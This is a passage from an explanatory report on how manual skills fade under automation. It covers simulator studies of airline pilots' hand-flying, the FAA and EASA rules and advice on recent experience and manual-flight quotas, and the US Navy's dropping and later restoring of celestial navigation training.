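Long-haul pilots get much less practice than these short-haul crews. *Flying the Needles* (Haslbeck and Hoermann, 2016) compared the two kinds of flying using 126 pilots from one European airline. The airline chose them at random, which avoids the problem that confident flyers may be more willing to volunteer. *Stirring the Pot* (Haslbeck, Hoermann and Gontar, 2018) reanalysed the same flights and described the four groups.

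| Group | Pilots | Average total flying hours | Average landings in past 30 days | Average years since flight school |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short-haul first officers | 39 | 3,438 | 16.1 | 5.8 |
| Long-haul first officers | 28 | 7,204 | 2.4 | 12.2 |
| Short-haul captains | 30 | 11,276 | 16.6 | 18.1 |
| Long-haul captains | 29 | 14,969 | 3.5 | 24.4 |

First officers are copilots. The long-haul ones landed about as often as the copilot who was flying Air France 447.

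In a simulator test, the autopilot and flight director failed eight minutes before touchdown on an approach to Munich. The pilots had to follow the radio beams by hand using raw instrument data, in gusty wind, with cloud down to 270 feet. The strongest predictor of how closely they followed the beams was whether they flew short-haul or long-haul, and the long-haul pilots did worse. Recent practice predicted accuracy better than total hours, hours on the aircraft type or time since flight school. The grouping helps separate the effects of recent practice and time since flight school, because the short-haul captains had left flight school about six years earlier than the long-haul first officers but landed seven times as often.

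In the later analysis, long-haul pilots were more likely to let the aircraft sit steadily to one side of the centreline, while short-haul pilots more often kept correcting. Pilots who mostly used the control stick to bank or change pitch separately also stayed closer to the ideal path than those who often did both at once.

### Mostly intact or eroded

Casner and colleagues describe control skills as reasonably well retained, while Haslbeck and Hoermann conclude that these skills fade among pilots on long-haul fleets. The two teams measured different things, so their findings conflict less than they seem to.

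Casner's team counted only large errors. A course deviation counted as an error if the needle reached the end of its scale, whereas licensing standards allow a deviation of no more than one dot, about half the scale. A pilot could therefore become noticeably less accurate without adding to the count. Haslbeck and Hoermann measured the size of every pilot's deviations, so they could detect much smaller differences.

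The studies also made different comparisons. Casner's team compared the same pilots with and without automation, while Haslbeck and Hoermann compared pilots with more and less practice, all without automation. Casner's study had no group of well-practised pilots to show how much better the others might have been. Haslbeck and Hoermann also set a harder task, a raw-data approach in gusts and low cloud. Casner's pilots also made many speed errors when their workload rose during the missed approach.

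Other studies suggest that pilots can lose enough precision to fall below licensing standards. *A Flight Simulator Study to Evaluate Manual Flying Skills of Airline Pilots* (Haslbeck, Kirchner and colleagues, 2014) compared two extremes, long-haul captains and short-haul first officers. On a hand-flown approach, seven of 27 captains exceeded the licensing limits, against two of 30 first officers. With groups this size, that gap could be due to chance, but the captains' typical deviations were also more than twice as large, a highly significant difference. In a study by Gillen, published by the Flight Safety Foundation, 30 US airline pilots flew five basic instrument manoeuvres without automation and performed below the standard for an airline transport pilot's certificate, although they had rated their own skills above it.

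Control skills therefore seem to decline gradually from a high level. Most pilots can still fly an ordinary approach by hand, but those with little recent practice have a smaller margin for error in difficult conditions. The cognitive failures in Casner's study were more serious, because a pilot who holds a steady altitude and heading can still be in the wrong place.

### What the designs leave uncertain

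None of these studies tested airline pilots before they began relying on automation. Casner's pilots remembered thorough early training, but nobody knows how well they would have navigated by beacon 20 years earlier. Mengelkoch and colleagues measured actual forgetting by testing the same people twice. However, those people had taken a complete break from practice between tests and had far less experience than airline pilots.

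The researchers also did not control how much each pilot practised. Ebbatson noted that a pilot's attitude affects how often they switch off the automation, so some pilots may hand-fly more partly because they are already good at it. This is less of a problem for Haslbeck and Hoermann, because long-haul work limits how many landings every pilot makes. But their long-haul pilots flew an Airbus A340 simulator and their short-haul pilots an A320. Airbus designed the two aircraft to handle alike, but the A340 weighs more than four times as much, so the experiment cannot fully separate the effects of aircraft and practice.

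A stronger test would measure pilots' skills, assign them at random to different amounts of hand-flying for several months, and measure them again. *Objective Evaluation of the Retention of Manual Control Skills*, an experiment at Delft University of Technology in the Netherlands, has some of these features. Researchers trained 38 novices to keep a simulated aircraft's pitch and roll steady, then divided them into three groups. One group was retested after six months, another after three and six, and the third after two, four and six. Each retest also gives a little practice, so comparing the groups at six months can show how much occasional practice helps. However, novices doing one laboratory task are a poor guide to experienced airline crews, and the experiment did not cover navigation or fault diagnosis.

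Lubold, Finseth and colleagues (2024) studied cognitive skills in *Cognitive Skill Degradation*, a report for the FAA. They compared eight pilots who met the US recent-experience rule with eight who had last flown six to 12 months earlier and eight who had been away for 12 to 24 months. The pilots flew seven scenarios on a route from Phoenix to Los Angeles. Knowledge of how the flight management system, autopilot and autothrottle work together seemed more likely to fade than other kinds of knowledge. Gathering information, combining it and making estimates suffered more than planning, predicting and communicating. The researchers concluded that time away did not fully explain the differences. With eight pilots in each group, differences between individuals could easily look like effects of a long absence.

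More recent publications add few measurements. Leonidov (2025), in *Methods for Preventing the Degradation of Manual Flying Skills*, proposes a training programme and says Casner's team found a 30 per cent decline in cognitive skills over four months. However, Casner's team tested each pilot on a single day and did not measure a rate of decline. An industry survey that the trade publisher Halldale covered in 2025, in *Global Survey Reveals Manual Flight Skills Crisis*, is further evidence that people in aviation are worried about manual flying skills. But the survey did not test anyone's flying, and Gillen's results suggest that pilots do not judge their own skill reliably.

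### Why one number of hours is not enough

Pilots could meet a monthly quota of manual flying hours entirely by following the flight director. Casner and colleagues doubt that flying this way keeps instrument scanning sharp, and following the flight director gives pilots no practice at navigating without the computer or working out which instrument is wrong.

The evidence supports setting separate practice requirements for separate skills. Occasional raw-data approaches may be enough to maintain control skills in pilots who learned them well. Navigation and fault diagnosis probably need more frequent practice, perhaps on computer-based simulators, and the faults should be unrehearsed. Casner and colleagues warn that their findings might not hold for pilots whose early training included less hand-flying, so future captains may need more practice than today's.

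The studies do not establish how often pilots should do this practice. Ebbatson found that pilots who had hand-flown more approaches recently tended to fly better, but he did not identify the minimum number needed for acceptable performance. An airline that set a quota of three or ten approaches a month would still lack the evidence the FAA asks for.

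## What aviation regulators require, recommend and measure

Regulators have had to write rules without knowing how much practice pilots need. Binding US rules cover recent takeoffs and landings and a short list of manoeuvres that airline pilots must fly by hand in a simulator. The FAA and its European counterpart, EASA, have issued only advice on hand-flying during ordinary flights.

### The 90-day rule and automatic landings

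US airline captains and copilots may serve on a flight only if they have made three takeoffs and three landings in that type of aircraft in the preceding 90 days (*§ 121.439 Pilot qualification*, Title 14 of the online Code of Federal Regulations, or eCFR, July 2026 version). Takeoffs and landings in an approved full flight simulator count.

A pilot who misses the deadline must make three takeoffs and landings in front of a check pilot, including a takeoff with a simulated engine failure, an instrument landing in the poorest conditions the airline may accept, and a landing to a full stop. The check pilot must then certify that the pilot is proficient, and can require further manoeuvres before doing so. Relief pilots on long-haul fleets, who take over while their colleagues rest, often regain their landing currency in a simulator, according to *Flying*'s *Do airline crews have the same recency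 requirements as GA pilots?* Airlines sent many domestic pilots to do the same during the pandemic.

Many airliners can land automatically, so how much hand-flying the rule secures depends on whether automatic landings count. Section 121.439 requires the pilot to have "made" the landings but does not specify who or what must move the controls. Two stricter rules require the pilot to have been the "sole manipulator of the flight controls". The eCFR's *§ 61.57 Recent flight experience* covers pilots in command generally, and its *§ 135.247 Pilot qualifications* covers smaller commercial operators, such as charter companies. But section 61.57 exempts airline captains who meet the airline rules.

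Even that wording may not exclude the autopilot. In a letter interpreting the phrase, the FAA's *Legal Interpretation on the Application of 14 CFR §§ 61.51*, an FAA lawyer concluded that pilots could log time on autopilot as time at the controls, because the FAA treats managing an autopilot as equivalent to manipulating the controls. The letter concerns only logbooks. Jared Allen, a lawyer for the Aircraft Owners and Pilots Association (AOPA), dates it to March 2015 in AOPA's *Logging flight time and instrument experience when the autopilot is engaged*. He infers that an approach on autopilot would also count towards the six instrument approaches that section 61.57 requires every six months, though he suggests that pilots hand-fly a few for practice.

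The FAA does not appear to have published a ruling on whether automatic landings count under the 90-day rule. Nothing in the wording excludes them, and the reasoning in the letter seems to allow them. Takeoffs, however, usually require some hand-flying. Pilots may not use the autopilot below 500 feet after takeoff unless the aircraft's manual specifies a lower height and the FAA approves it, according to *Enhanced FAA Oversight Could Reduce Hazards* (2016), an audit by the US Department of Transportation (DOT) Office of Inspector General. An aircraft climbing at 2,500 feet a minute passes 500 feet after 12 seconds. On the loosest reading, a pilot could therefore meet the rule with three takeoffs and only 36 seconds of hand-flying in the air every three months, probably while following the flight director. Most pilots do far more because they usually land by hand, but the rule does not clearly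 require them to.

### Where 90 days and six months came from

The 90-day period dates back at least to the Civil Aeronautics Board's *Civil Air Regulations Part 43* (1947). The board, which made US aviation rules before the FAA existed, required pilots carrying passengers to have made five takeoffs and landings within 90 days, in an aircraft of the same type and class and of similar power. A pilot flying on instruments needed six hours of instrument flight in the preceding six months.

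Today's rules keep both periods but require three landings instead of five, and replace six hours of instrument flight with six approaches, plus practice in flying holding patterns and tracking a course. Counting approaches is probably better than counting hours, because a pilot could have met the old requirement with long stretches of straight flight in cloud. But the current rule requires pilots to track the course using electronic navigation systems, so it doesn't preserve the skill of navigating without them.

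Neither the 1947 regulations nor the current ones give a reason for the figures. A quarter and a half-year are convenient calendar periods, and their long use is not evidence that anyone based them on how quickly skills fade.

The 90-day rule is also older than automatic landing in airline service. The Federal Aviation Agency's *Minimum Altitudes for Use of Automatic Pilot*, an amendment that followed a proposal of June 1965, allowed airlines to seek permission to use an autopilot all the way to touchdown. In 1947 a requirement to land was in effect a requirement to land by hand, so nobody needed to specify the method. A rule that requires a task without specifying the method can stop protecting the unaided skill once a machine can do the task.

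Under the 1947 regulations, flight instructors could keep their instructing privilege either by giving ten hours of instruction in 12 months or by demonstrating continued proficiency. Those with few chances to practise could therefore prove their skill in a test. Later rules on hand-flying have mostly not offered this choice.

### Manoeuvres that airline pilots must fly by hand

More directly, the eCFR's *§ 121.423 Pilots* requires airline pilots to practise flying by hand in a simulator at low speed, with unreliable airspeed readings, and through an instrument departure and arrival. They must also practise recovering from an upset (an unintended and potentially dangerous attitude or speed), a bounced landing and a full stall. They must repeat the bounced-landing training every 36 months and the rest every 24 months.

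The FAA created these requirements in *Qualification, Service, and Use of Crewmembers and Aircraft Dispatchers*, a rule published in the Federal Register in 2013. Its stated background includes NTSB recommendations and a law that Congress passed in 2010, after the Colgan 3407 crash. Airlines did not have to comply until 2019, ten years after the accident, according to the DOT Office of Inspector General. Other binding training rules add hand-flown exercises, which the FAA lists in its 2022 circular, including a takeoff with a simulated engine failure and an instrument approach with one engine out.

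Of the US rules, these exercises come closest to setting a minimum amount of practice for unaided skill. They also resemble a minimum performance standard, because pilots must complete them satisfactorily, although section 121.423 sets no numerical tolerances. The two-year interval between exercises is long compared with the four months in which Mengelkoch and colleagues found that pilots' recall of procedures had faded, though airline pilots have other training and checks in between. The section also does not specify an altitude for the stall exercise, so it does not guarantee the high-altitude practice that the BEA wanted after Air France 447.

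"Manually controlled" flight can also include automated guidance, since the FAA counts following the flight director as manual flight. In 2016 the DOT Office of Inspector General found that the existing requirements for takeoffs, landings and abnormal events allowed various levels of automation. One pilot who conducted evaluations for the FAA told the auditors that most pilots "turn on the autopilot as soon as they can" during a graded flight, to reduce the chance of an error. Such a test measures how well pilots fly with the automation they normally use.

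### Advice on hand-flying during ordinary flights

The FAA first addressed hand-flying on ordinary flights in *Manual Flight Operations* (2013), a one-page Safety Alert for Operators (SAFO 13002). It encouraged airlines to let pilots hand-fly when their workload was low and when they were outside reduced vertical separation minimum (RVSM) airspace. In RVSM airspace, aircraft above 29,000 feet may fly only 1,000 feet apart vertically, and airlines rely on the autopilot to hold altitude.

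Three months later, Europe's regulator, EASA, issued a similar bulletin, *Manual Flight Training and Operations* (2013). The FAA then expanded its advice in SAFO 17007, *Manual Flight Operations Proficiency* (2017), and in a 2022 circular, AC 120-123.

| Document | How much to hand-fly | Who decides when | Quotas |
|---|---|---|---|
| FAA alert, January 2013 | "Appropriate opportunities", with no amount given | Airline policy | Not mentioned |
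| EASA bulletin, April 2013 | "Appropriate opportunities", with no amount given | Airline policy, agreed with the national authority | Not mentioned |
| FAA alert, May 2017 | At least periodically, a whole departure and arrival, and potentially a whole flight, if practicable and permissible | The captain, case by case | Avoid unless based on scientific evidence |
| FAA circular, November 2022 | At least periodically, a whole departure and arrival, and potentially a whole flight | The captain, case by case | Avoid unless based on validated scientific evidence |

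None of these documents binds an airline. The circular carries somewhat more weight than the alerts because it describes one acceptable way to satisfy the binding training rules, though an airline may propose another.

The EASA bulletin treats hand-flying as a risk as well as a form of practice. It recommends that airlines use recorded flight data to check whether more hand-flying makes their flights less precise, and adjust their policies accordingly. This is sensible, since a tired crew in busy airspace may well be safer on autopilot. EASA also found that European airlines' policies varied widely. Some required full automation at all times except takeoff and landing, while others encouraged crews to disconnect the automation whenever possible below a certain altitude.

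The FAA circular specifically addresses long flights that carry extra pilots, because some of those pilots may go weeks without a turn at the controls. It recommends policies that give them hands-on experience "on a consistent basis", but it doesn't define "consistent".

While the FAA was encouraging hand-flying, it was also allowing more use of automation. When it proposed letting pilots use the autopilot at lower altitudes, it cited a complaint that the existing limits were unduly restrictive and would hold back new technology. The FAA (2014) issued the final rule on those altitudes 13 months after its first alert on hand-flying. By the time of the 2016 audit, it had also introduced more than 1,550 flight procedures that use advanced automation, and the DOT Office of Inspector General expected pilots' opportunities to fly by hand to shrink further. The FAA had good reasons for these changes,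 since precise routes save fuel and fit more aircraft into the same airspace, but the changes reduced the hand-flying practice that its alerts recommended.

### Where the advice came from

The FAA's first alert cites an analysis of normal flights, incidents and accidents that had found an increase in manual handling errors. The EASA bulletin refers to recent studies and EASA's own survey on cockpit automation. Neither document names a specific accident, although the FAA's guidance is commonly traced to Air France 447. The dates make that link plausible, because the FAA issued its alert six months after the BEA published its final report on the accident in July 2012.

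The FAA's concern was much older. After an Airbus A300 crashed at Nagoya, Japan, in 1994, the FAA (1996) studied how crews work with automation. Two US bodies that bring regulators and industry together later set up the joint PARC/CAST Flight Deck Automation Working Group to update that study. AIN's *Working Group Outlines Recommendations for Human-automation Interaction* (2014), an aviation trade press article, traces the group's origins to the period after an American Airlines crash near Cali, Colombia, in 1995.

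The DOT Office of Inspector General attributes the 2013 alert largely to concerns raised by this working group and by a pilot training committee that reported in 2011. The working group published its report eight months after the alert, so the FAA probably acted on findings it had seen before they were published. Air France 447 may have added urgency, and the simulator exercises in stalls and unreliable airspeed closely match what happened on that flight. But the FAA was already working on the problem, and Colgan 3407 is the accident that appears most clearly in the history of its binding training rule.

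The alert's claim of an increase in errors is hard to check because the FAA gave no figures. The *Report of the PARC/CAST Flight Deck Automation WG* (2013) found that over 60 per cent of the accident reports it reviewed identified a manual handling error as a factor. This is a share of accidents, so it does not show whether such errors were becoming more common.

The group's category of manual handling errors was also very broad, covering poor control of speed and flight path as well as wrong flap settings, missed taxiways and mismanaged autothrottle. Some of these errors have little to do with hand-flying, and a pilot could make any of them without having lost a skill.

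The working group explained that a binding rule would have been difficult to justify because US regulators weigh a new rule's costs against its benefits, and airline accidents are so rare that any further requirement can prevent only a few. The group recommended that the FAA develop "standards and guidance" for maintaining manual skills, but for ordinary flights the FAA produced only guidance.

### The advice against quotas

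In this series of documents, the FAA first warned about quotas in 2017, in an alert based on recommendations from a joint committee of the agency and the airline industry. The FAA advised airlines to avoid quotas for manual flying, such as ten hours a month, "unless based on scientific evidence". In 2022 it added the word "validated". Ebbatson's correlation is scientific evidence, but it would hardly validate a particular number. In the passage, the FAA does not explain what would count as validation or who would have to do it.

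The warning covers only ordinary flights, not simulator training, where the FAA itself requires certain manoeuvres every two years. An airline could still adopt a quota without breaking any rule.

#### The case against a quota

The FAA does not explain its warning, but the main reason is fairly clear from the surrounding text, which advises against blanket policies such as forbidding hand-flying at night or always requiring it in clear daylight. The FAA wants the captain to weigh the circumstances of each flight instead. A pilot who needs two more hours of hand-flying by the end of the month has a reason to switch off the autopilot in bad weather or heavy traffic, when the extra workload is most dangerous.

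Ten hours a month would also be very hard to achieve. Suppose each flight on which a pilot handles both takeoff and landing offers about 40 minutes of climb and descent below 29,000 feet. In the sample that Haslbeck, Hoermann and Gontar described, short-haul first officers made about 16 landings in 30 days. That would give them 10.7 hours, so they would need to hand-fly almost every climb and descent. Long-haul first officers made 2.4 landings, which would give them only 1.6 hours.

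Pilots who met such a quota might still lose the skill they need in an emergency. The DOT Office of Inspector General recounts that 80 per cent of the pilots in Gillen's study reported typically hand-flying below 10,000 feet. Yet on a five-point scale where 4 met the FAA's standard, the group's average scores ranged from 2.4 for holding patterns to 3.2 for takeoffs. The test allowed only basic instruments, and many of the pilots were probably used to following a flight director. They may also have misreported their habits.

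#### The case for a quota

Captains are better able to judge whether conditions on a particular evening suit hand-flying than whether a copilot has practised enough over the past three months. On any single flight, leaving the autopilot on has almost no downside and removes a small risk, so a series of reasonable decisions can leave pilots with hardly any practice. Pilots who overestimate their skill, as those in Gillen's study did, are also poor judges of when they need more practice.

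The FAA does not apply its demand for evidence consistently. Its 90-day rule is itself a quota, and the regulations have never given a scientific basis for the figure. The agency could fairly reply that three landings are easy to fit into normal work, so the rule rarely pushes anyone into a bad decision. But that defence depends on the number being small and the task routine, not on validated evidence.

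The advice also makes the missing evidence harder to obtain. If airlines adopted different quotas, researchers could compare their pilots. An airline could still run a formal trial, which would produce better evidence than a comparison between airlines that differ in many other ways.

The FAA's warning is much more convincing against ten hours a month than against quotas in general, because most of the objections apply to a large quota counted in hours. A rule could instead require pilots to hand-fly a few raw-data approaches each quarter, with a simulator session for anyone who fell short. The captain could then still refuse hand-flying on any given day, and pilots would practice the instrument scanning that the flight director makes unnecessary. The right number of approaches would still be a guess, but a low one would do little harm if it were wrong.

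#### Testing instead of counting

An FAA circular recommends that airlines regularly evaluate how well pilots fly by hand and continue each exercise to a realistic end. Its example is a runaway trim, a fault in which the system that balances the forces on the controls keeps driving them in one direction. A check that ends after the pilot completes the first steps from memory does not show whether the pilot could then run the checklists, talk to air traffic control and land the damaged aircraft.

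This approach would make a quota less necessary, because a pilot who passed a demanding test would have the skill regardless of how they had kept it up. But it depends on airlines setting such tests. The Flight Safety Foundation notes that assessments of airline pilots once focused on manual flying and now give heavy weight to how well pilots manage the cockpit's automated systems.

### Whether airlines followed the advice

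Nobody measured how much pilots hand-flew before the 2013 alert, so there is no baseline for judging its effect. The PARC/CAST Flight Deck Automation Working Group found a similar lack of data when it interviewed airlines, manufacturers and training organisations. Almost every group mentioned a possible decline in manual skills, but few could offer direct evidence, because airlines do not usually collect data on those skills. Interviewees did not agree on which skills make up manual flying, how they decay or what would preserve them. One airline had already added a simulator session for all its pilots and changed its policy to encourage more hand-flying.

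The working group did have some data from observers who ride in the cockpit on ordinary flights. These observers recorded what crews did after an unstable approach, one in which the aircraft is not properly set up to land. Crews went around in only 3 per cent of cases, and 98 per cent of those go-arounds exceeded some limit, such as the maximum speed for the flaps. Casner's pilots also made many speed errors during go-arounds. The figures suggest that crews struggle with a demanding task they seldom perform, but don't show whether earlier pilots did it better.

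The DOT Office of Inspector General checked the advice most directly. Between March 2014 and November 2015, its auditors visited nine airlines chosen at random from 81, ranging from United Airlines to small charter companies. Two of the nine discouraged hand-flying under normal conditions. Because the sample was so small, the share of all US airlines that did so could plausibly have been anywhere from about 3 to 60 per cent.

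One of those two airlines told its pilots to use the highest level of automation and to hand-fly only in "low-threat" environments. The auditors noted that this policy appeared to reflect the FAA's recommendation. But the airline's senior managers said its pilots rarely, if ever, flew in such environments. The alert had encouraged hand-flying in favourable conditions but did not require airlines to make sure those conditions occurred, so an airline could follow its wording and still give its pilots almost no practice.

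Training did not reliably make up the difference. None of the nine airlines' initial simulator programmes specified how much time pilots should spend flying manually. One airline emphasised hand-flying for first officers, while another encouraged crews to use full automation even in the simulator. The FAA had given its inspectors no guidance on judging whether pilots were getting enough practice.

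The auditors also found that only two of the nine airlines analysed their data to see how much pilots used the autopilot. Senior FAA officials estimated that automation was in use for 90 per cent of flight time, but said no industry-wide analysis had validated the figure. The office's web summary, also titled *Enhanced FAA Oversight Could Reduce Hazards*, repeats the estimate without this caveat.

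An average would also hide large differences between pilots. A long-haul first officer who flies 60 hours a month and hand-flies all of the 1.6 hours available in the earlier calculation would still spend 97 per cent of those hours on autopilot.

#### How the FAA responded

The DOT Office of Inspector General recommended that the FAA define measures of pilot monitoring, the task of watching the flight path, the automation and the other pilot's actions. Only five of the 19 simulator training plans the auditors reviewed specifically mentioned monitoring. The office also recommended that the FAA develop standards for determining whether pilots receive enough training opportunities to maintain their manual skills.

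The FAA partly accepted the first recommendation. It offered to define monitoring duties but rejected metrics as a basis for training. It accepted the second recommendation and argued that its 2013 training rule already addressed it. The auditors replied that the FAA had not explained how it knew the new exercises would be sufficient. They left both recommendations open when they published the audit in January 2016.

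The FAA's later circular improved the advice but did not settle that question. It suggests that airlines check their policies against test results, pilot surveys, cockpit observations and recorded flight data. It leaves the analysis to each airline and sets no common measure of how much pilots fly by hand. Such a measure looks feasible, since two airlines in the audit were already analysing autopilot use. It would show whether the advice had changed how much pilots fly by hand, though not how well they fly.

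### The position in 2026

As of July 2026, binding US rules set no minimum for hand-flying on ordinary flights. Beyond the 90-day rule and the simulator exercises, how much pilots practice depends on airline policy and the captain's decisions.

The US promoted its guidance internationally by presenting a draft of the FAA's circular to ICAO's Assembly shortly before the FAA completed it. The information paper, *Update on U.S. Flight Path Management Advisory Circular* (2022), carries ICAO's name but sets out the US position. It recommended that airlines identify suitable opportunities for manual flight and invited other countries to review the draft, but did not propose an international minimum.

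## Skills dropped at sea: celestial navigation and Morse code

Airline pilots still have to learn to fly by hand, even if they rarely do it afterwards. The US Navy, by contrast, stopped teaching its officers celestial navigation, which is finding a ship's position from the sun and stars, and started again a few years later. Merchant shipping gave up Morse code, the short and long signals that ships once used to call for help by radio, and has not brought it back.

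### How a sextant fix works

A navigator fixes a ship's position by measuring how high several stars stand above the horizon. According to HeraldNet's *Naval Academy students again learn to sail by the stars*, this requires a sextant, the exact time, an almanac and a good deal of calculation. The navigator slides an arm on the sextant until its mirrors make the star appear to touch the horizon, then reads off the star's angle above the horizon. The reading needs small corrections, such as for the height of the navigator's eye above the water and for the way the atmosphere bends light.

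The navigator also notes the time to the second, because the earth is turning. With the time and the almanac, they can work out the point on the earth's surface that was directly beneath the star at that moment. A clock error of four seconds shifts the calculated point by up to one nautical mile (1.85 kilometres).

A star's angle above the horizon gives the ship's distance from the point on Earth directly beneath the star. The angle is 90 degrees at that point and falls by one degree for every 60 nautical miles away from it. If the star is at 50 degrees, the angle has fallen by 40 degrees, so the ship is somewhere on a circle with a radius of 2,400 nautical miles around that point.

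Nobody draws a circle that size on a chart. The navigator starts from a rough estimate of the ship's position and calculates how high the star should stand there:

sin *h* = sin *L* × sin *d* + cos *L* × cos *d* × cos *t*

Here *h* is the star's expected height, *L* is the ship's estimated latitude, *d* is the latitude of the point beneath the star, and *t* is the difference in longitude between the two. Suppose the formula gives 49 degrees 52 minutes, but the sextant reading was 50 degrees. One minute of angle (a sixtieth of a degree) corresponds to one nautical mile, and the star is higher than expected, so the ship is eight miles closer to the point beneath the star than estimated. The navigator measures eight miles from the estimated position towards the star and draws a line there at right angles to the star's direction. This *line of position* is a piece of the circle short enough to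 treat as straight.

A second star in a different direction gives a second line, and the ship is where the two cross. Navigators usually add a third star as a check. The three lines rarely meet at a single point, and a large triangle between them suggests one of the sights was poor.

Lieutenant Commander Ryan Rogers of the US Naval Academy told Military Times that a skilled navigator using celestial navigation can fix a ship's position to within about 1.5 miles, while GPS is accurate to within feet. An error of 1.5 miles hardly matters in mid-ocean, but it could put a ship aground in a narrow channel. Navigators can take star sights only around dawn and dusk, when the stars and the horizon are both visible, and cloud can prevent them for days.

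### When the Navy stopped and when it started again

Published dates for the end of celestial navigation in the US Navy range from 1998 to 2006, mainly because different parts of the Navy stopped at different times. According to *Charting a New Course* (Arneson, 2015), an article from the Naval Academy's public affairs office, the Academy removed the subject in 2006. The Naval Reserve Officers' Training Corps (ROTC), which trains future officers at civilian universities, had stopped teaching it in 2000, and the Navy's Officer Candidate School did not teach it.

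Military Times and the Los Angeles Times' *In the era of GPS, Naval Academy revives celestial navigation* give 1998 as the year the Academy ended its full course in celestial navigation. A curriculum review that began in 1996 had found the compulsory second-year course outdated. The Academy's superintendent consulted the commanders of Navy ships, then cut the course and added lessons on computer navigation. Some teaching of celestial navigation continued, so the last of it probably ended in 2006.

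The fleet also ended its training in 2006, a Navy spokeswoman told Military Times. In 2004, Rogers had spent two weeks studying the stars at a naval base before joining a cruiser where he never needed a sextant.

| Year | Change |
|---|---|
| 1998 | The Naval Academy ends its compulsory course but keeps some lessons |
| 2000 | ROTC units stop teaching the subject |
| 2006 | The Academy drops it completely, and the fleet ends its own training |
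| 2011 | Training returns for the navigators and assistant navigators of surface warships |
| 2015 | The Academy starts teaching the theory again, and three ROTC units begin trial courses |
| 2016 | Planned start of new training for enlisted navigation specialists |

The 2015 announcement attracted most of the publicity, but the officers who would have to navigate without GPS had resumed training four years earlier, after a gap of about five years. For most other new officers, the gap lasted between nine and 15 years, depending on where they trained.

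### How much came back

The Academy restored very little. Third-year students received three hours of "celestial familiarization" within a larger navigation course, with slides, homework and tests based on a textbook. An Academy spokeswoman told Ocean Navigator that they learned the theory but not how to use a sextant. In the 1990s, the Academy had tested students on taking sights, and they could have to enter as many as 20 figures for a single star.

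Students could get some practical experience elsewhere. Nearly 600 a year took part in summer cruises on small training vessels that introduced them to celestial navigation, according to Arneson. The Academy's offshore sailing team used it in a race to Bermuda, switching off GPS once the boats were 50 miles out.

The Navy's surface warfare school at Newport, Rhode Island, gave ships' navigators 26 hours of classroom work and sextant practice, nearly nine times what the Academy offered. They learned the whole process, including how to calculate and plot a fix.

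The Navy made the change binding by adding celestial navigation to the manual of core competencies for new officers, on the orders of the Chief of Naval Operations, its highest-ranking officer. The manual had not mentioned the subject in 2010. Arneson expected the addition to make the teaching an enduring requirement. But three hours of theory could meet that requirement, so it did not guarantee that officers could find a position by celestial navigation.

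### Why the Navy changed its mind

The Navy dropped celestial navigation mostly because training time was limited. In Michigan Public's *U.S. Navy Brings Back Navigation By The Stars For Officers*, Rear Admiral Michael White, who was in charge of the Navy's training, said that young officers had to learn a complex new electronic system that combines GPS, radar and other sources to show the ship's position and course. Those systems later became easier to use, which freed some training time.

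Much of the press coverage attributed the return to fear of cyberattack. Rogers said that the Navy had moved away from celestial navigation because computers worked so well, and had been left without a backup. An enemy could also jam GPS signals or shoot down the satellites. Arneson mentions cyber threats but writes that they are not the most likely cause of failure, since equipment wears out, ships lose electrical power and satellites malfunction.

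Another reason White gave was that officers should understand the basics of navigation. He compared an officer without that understanding to a driver who blindly follows a car's navigation system to the wrong place.

These reasons call for different training. An officer who knows roughly how position-finding works may notice an implausible position on a screen, and a few hours of theory might be enough to teach that. An officer who has to navigate without GPS must be able to take sights, reduce them to lines of position and plot the result, which takes practice. The Academy's three hours served White's purpose reasonably well but did almost nothing to provide the backup Rogers wanted.

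### How the Navy rebuilt the skill

The Navy could resume teaching celestial navigation fairly quickly because others had kept up the skill. The US Merchant Marine Academy, which trains officers for civilian ships, had never stopped teaching it, and one of its instructors shared his materials with the Naval Academy. The Coast Guard Academy had dropped its dedicated course but still taught some theory and had cadets use a sextant aboard its sailing ship. The Naval Academy had also kept its sextants, even though people asked about acquiring them in 1998.

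An earlier attempt to preserve the skill had failed. Terry Carraway, a retired Navy captain, founded the Navigation Foundation in the early 1980s to stay in touch with people who could teach celestial navigation if a national emergency required it. The foundation had more than 500 navigators at its peak, but it disbanded in 2002 because, Carraway said, the old navigators had "all passed away". Preserving a skill beyond the lifetimes of its current experts requires teaching it to new people.

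The Navy trained the people with the greatest need first, then extended the teaching to new officers and to quartermasters, the enlisted sailors who specialise in navigation. It lengthened its navigator course from four weeks to five in February 2015 and opened it to senior quartermasters, the U.S. Navy announced that year. Quartermasters can preserve the skill aboard ship while officers come and go. The Navy was still teaching it to new quartermasters in April 2026, when Glunt filmed a class near Chicago for *Surface Warfare Engineering School Command (SWESC) Great Lakes Trains Navy Quartermasters* (2026).

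By 2026 the navigator course had grown again, to seven weeks, according to the U.S. Department of War's *Graduates of Navy's Surface Navigation Course Steer Fleet* (2026). The course covers all kinds of navigation, including paper charts, radar and the sextant. Walter O'Donnell, who supervises it, wants students to learn the manual methods before the electronic ones so they can tell when a display looks wrong.

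The commander of the Navy's surface forces has also ordered every ship crossing open ocean to practise celestial navigation on the way. This is a kind of minimum practice requirement, stricter than anything the FAA asks of airline pilots on ordinary flights. But the department does not mention a minimum number of sights or a required accuracy, so a ship that took one noon sight of the sun in a two-week crossing might comply.

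There is little evidence that the training works. The longer course raised pass rates among enlisted students by 17 per cent, according to one of its instructors. That shows that more students can meet the course's standard at the end of seven weeks, but not whether they still can after a year at sea. O'Donnell also said that graduates boast of navigating 3,000 miles without GPS. If the boasts are true, some crews can do it, but crews that struggled are less likely to talk about it. The Navy does not appear to have published any test of how accurately its crews can fix a position with a sextant.

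### Testing watch officers after the 2017 collisions

The Navy has measured its junior officers' other basic skills more directly. In 2017 the destroyers USS Fitzgerald and USS John S. McCain collided with merchant ships in separate accidents that killed 17 sailors. A Navy review then found serious gaps in seamanship and navigation across the surface fleet.

In early 2018 the Navy put 164 randomly chosen junior officers through exercises in a ship simulator. All were on their first tour at sea and had qualified as officer of the deck, the person who runs the ship for the captain during a watch.

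| Assessors' judgement | Officers | Share |
|---|---|---|
| No concerns | 27 | 16 per cent |
| Some concerns | 108 | 66 per cent |
| Significant concerns | 29 | 18 per cent |

Most of the officers knew the international rules for avoiding collisions, but many had trouble applying them. They used radar poorly, and some did not act decisively when a collision was close. Casner and colleagues found a similar pattern in airline pilots, who could still work the equipment but lost track of the situation.

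Every officer checked had the qualification, so the Navy would have counted all 164 as competent if it had looked only at their records. Because it chose them at random, the results can also be used to estimate how similar officers in the rest of the fleet would have done. Allowing for chance, probably between 12 and 23 per cent of them would have raised no concerns.

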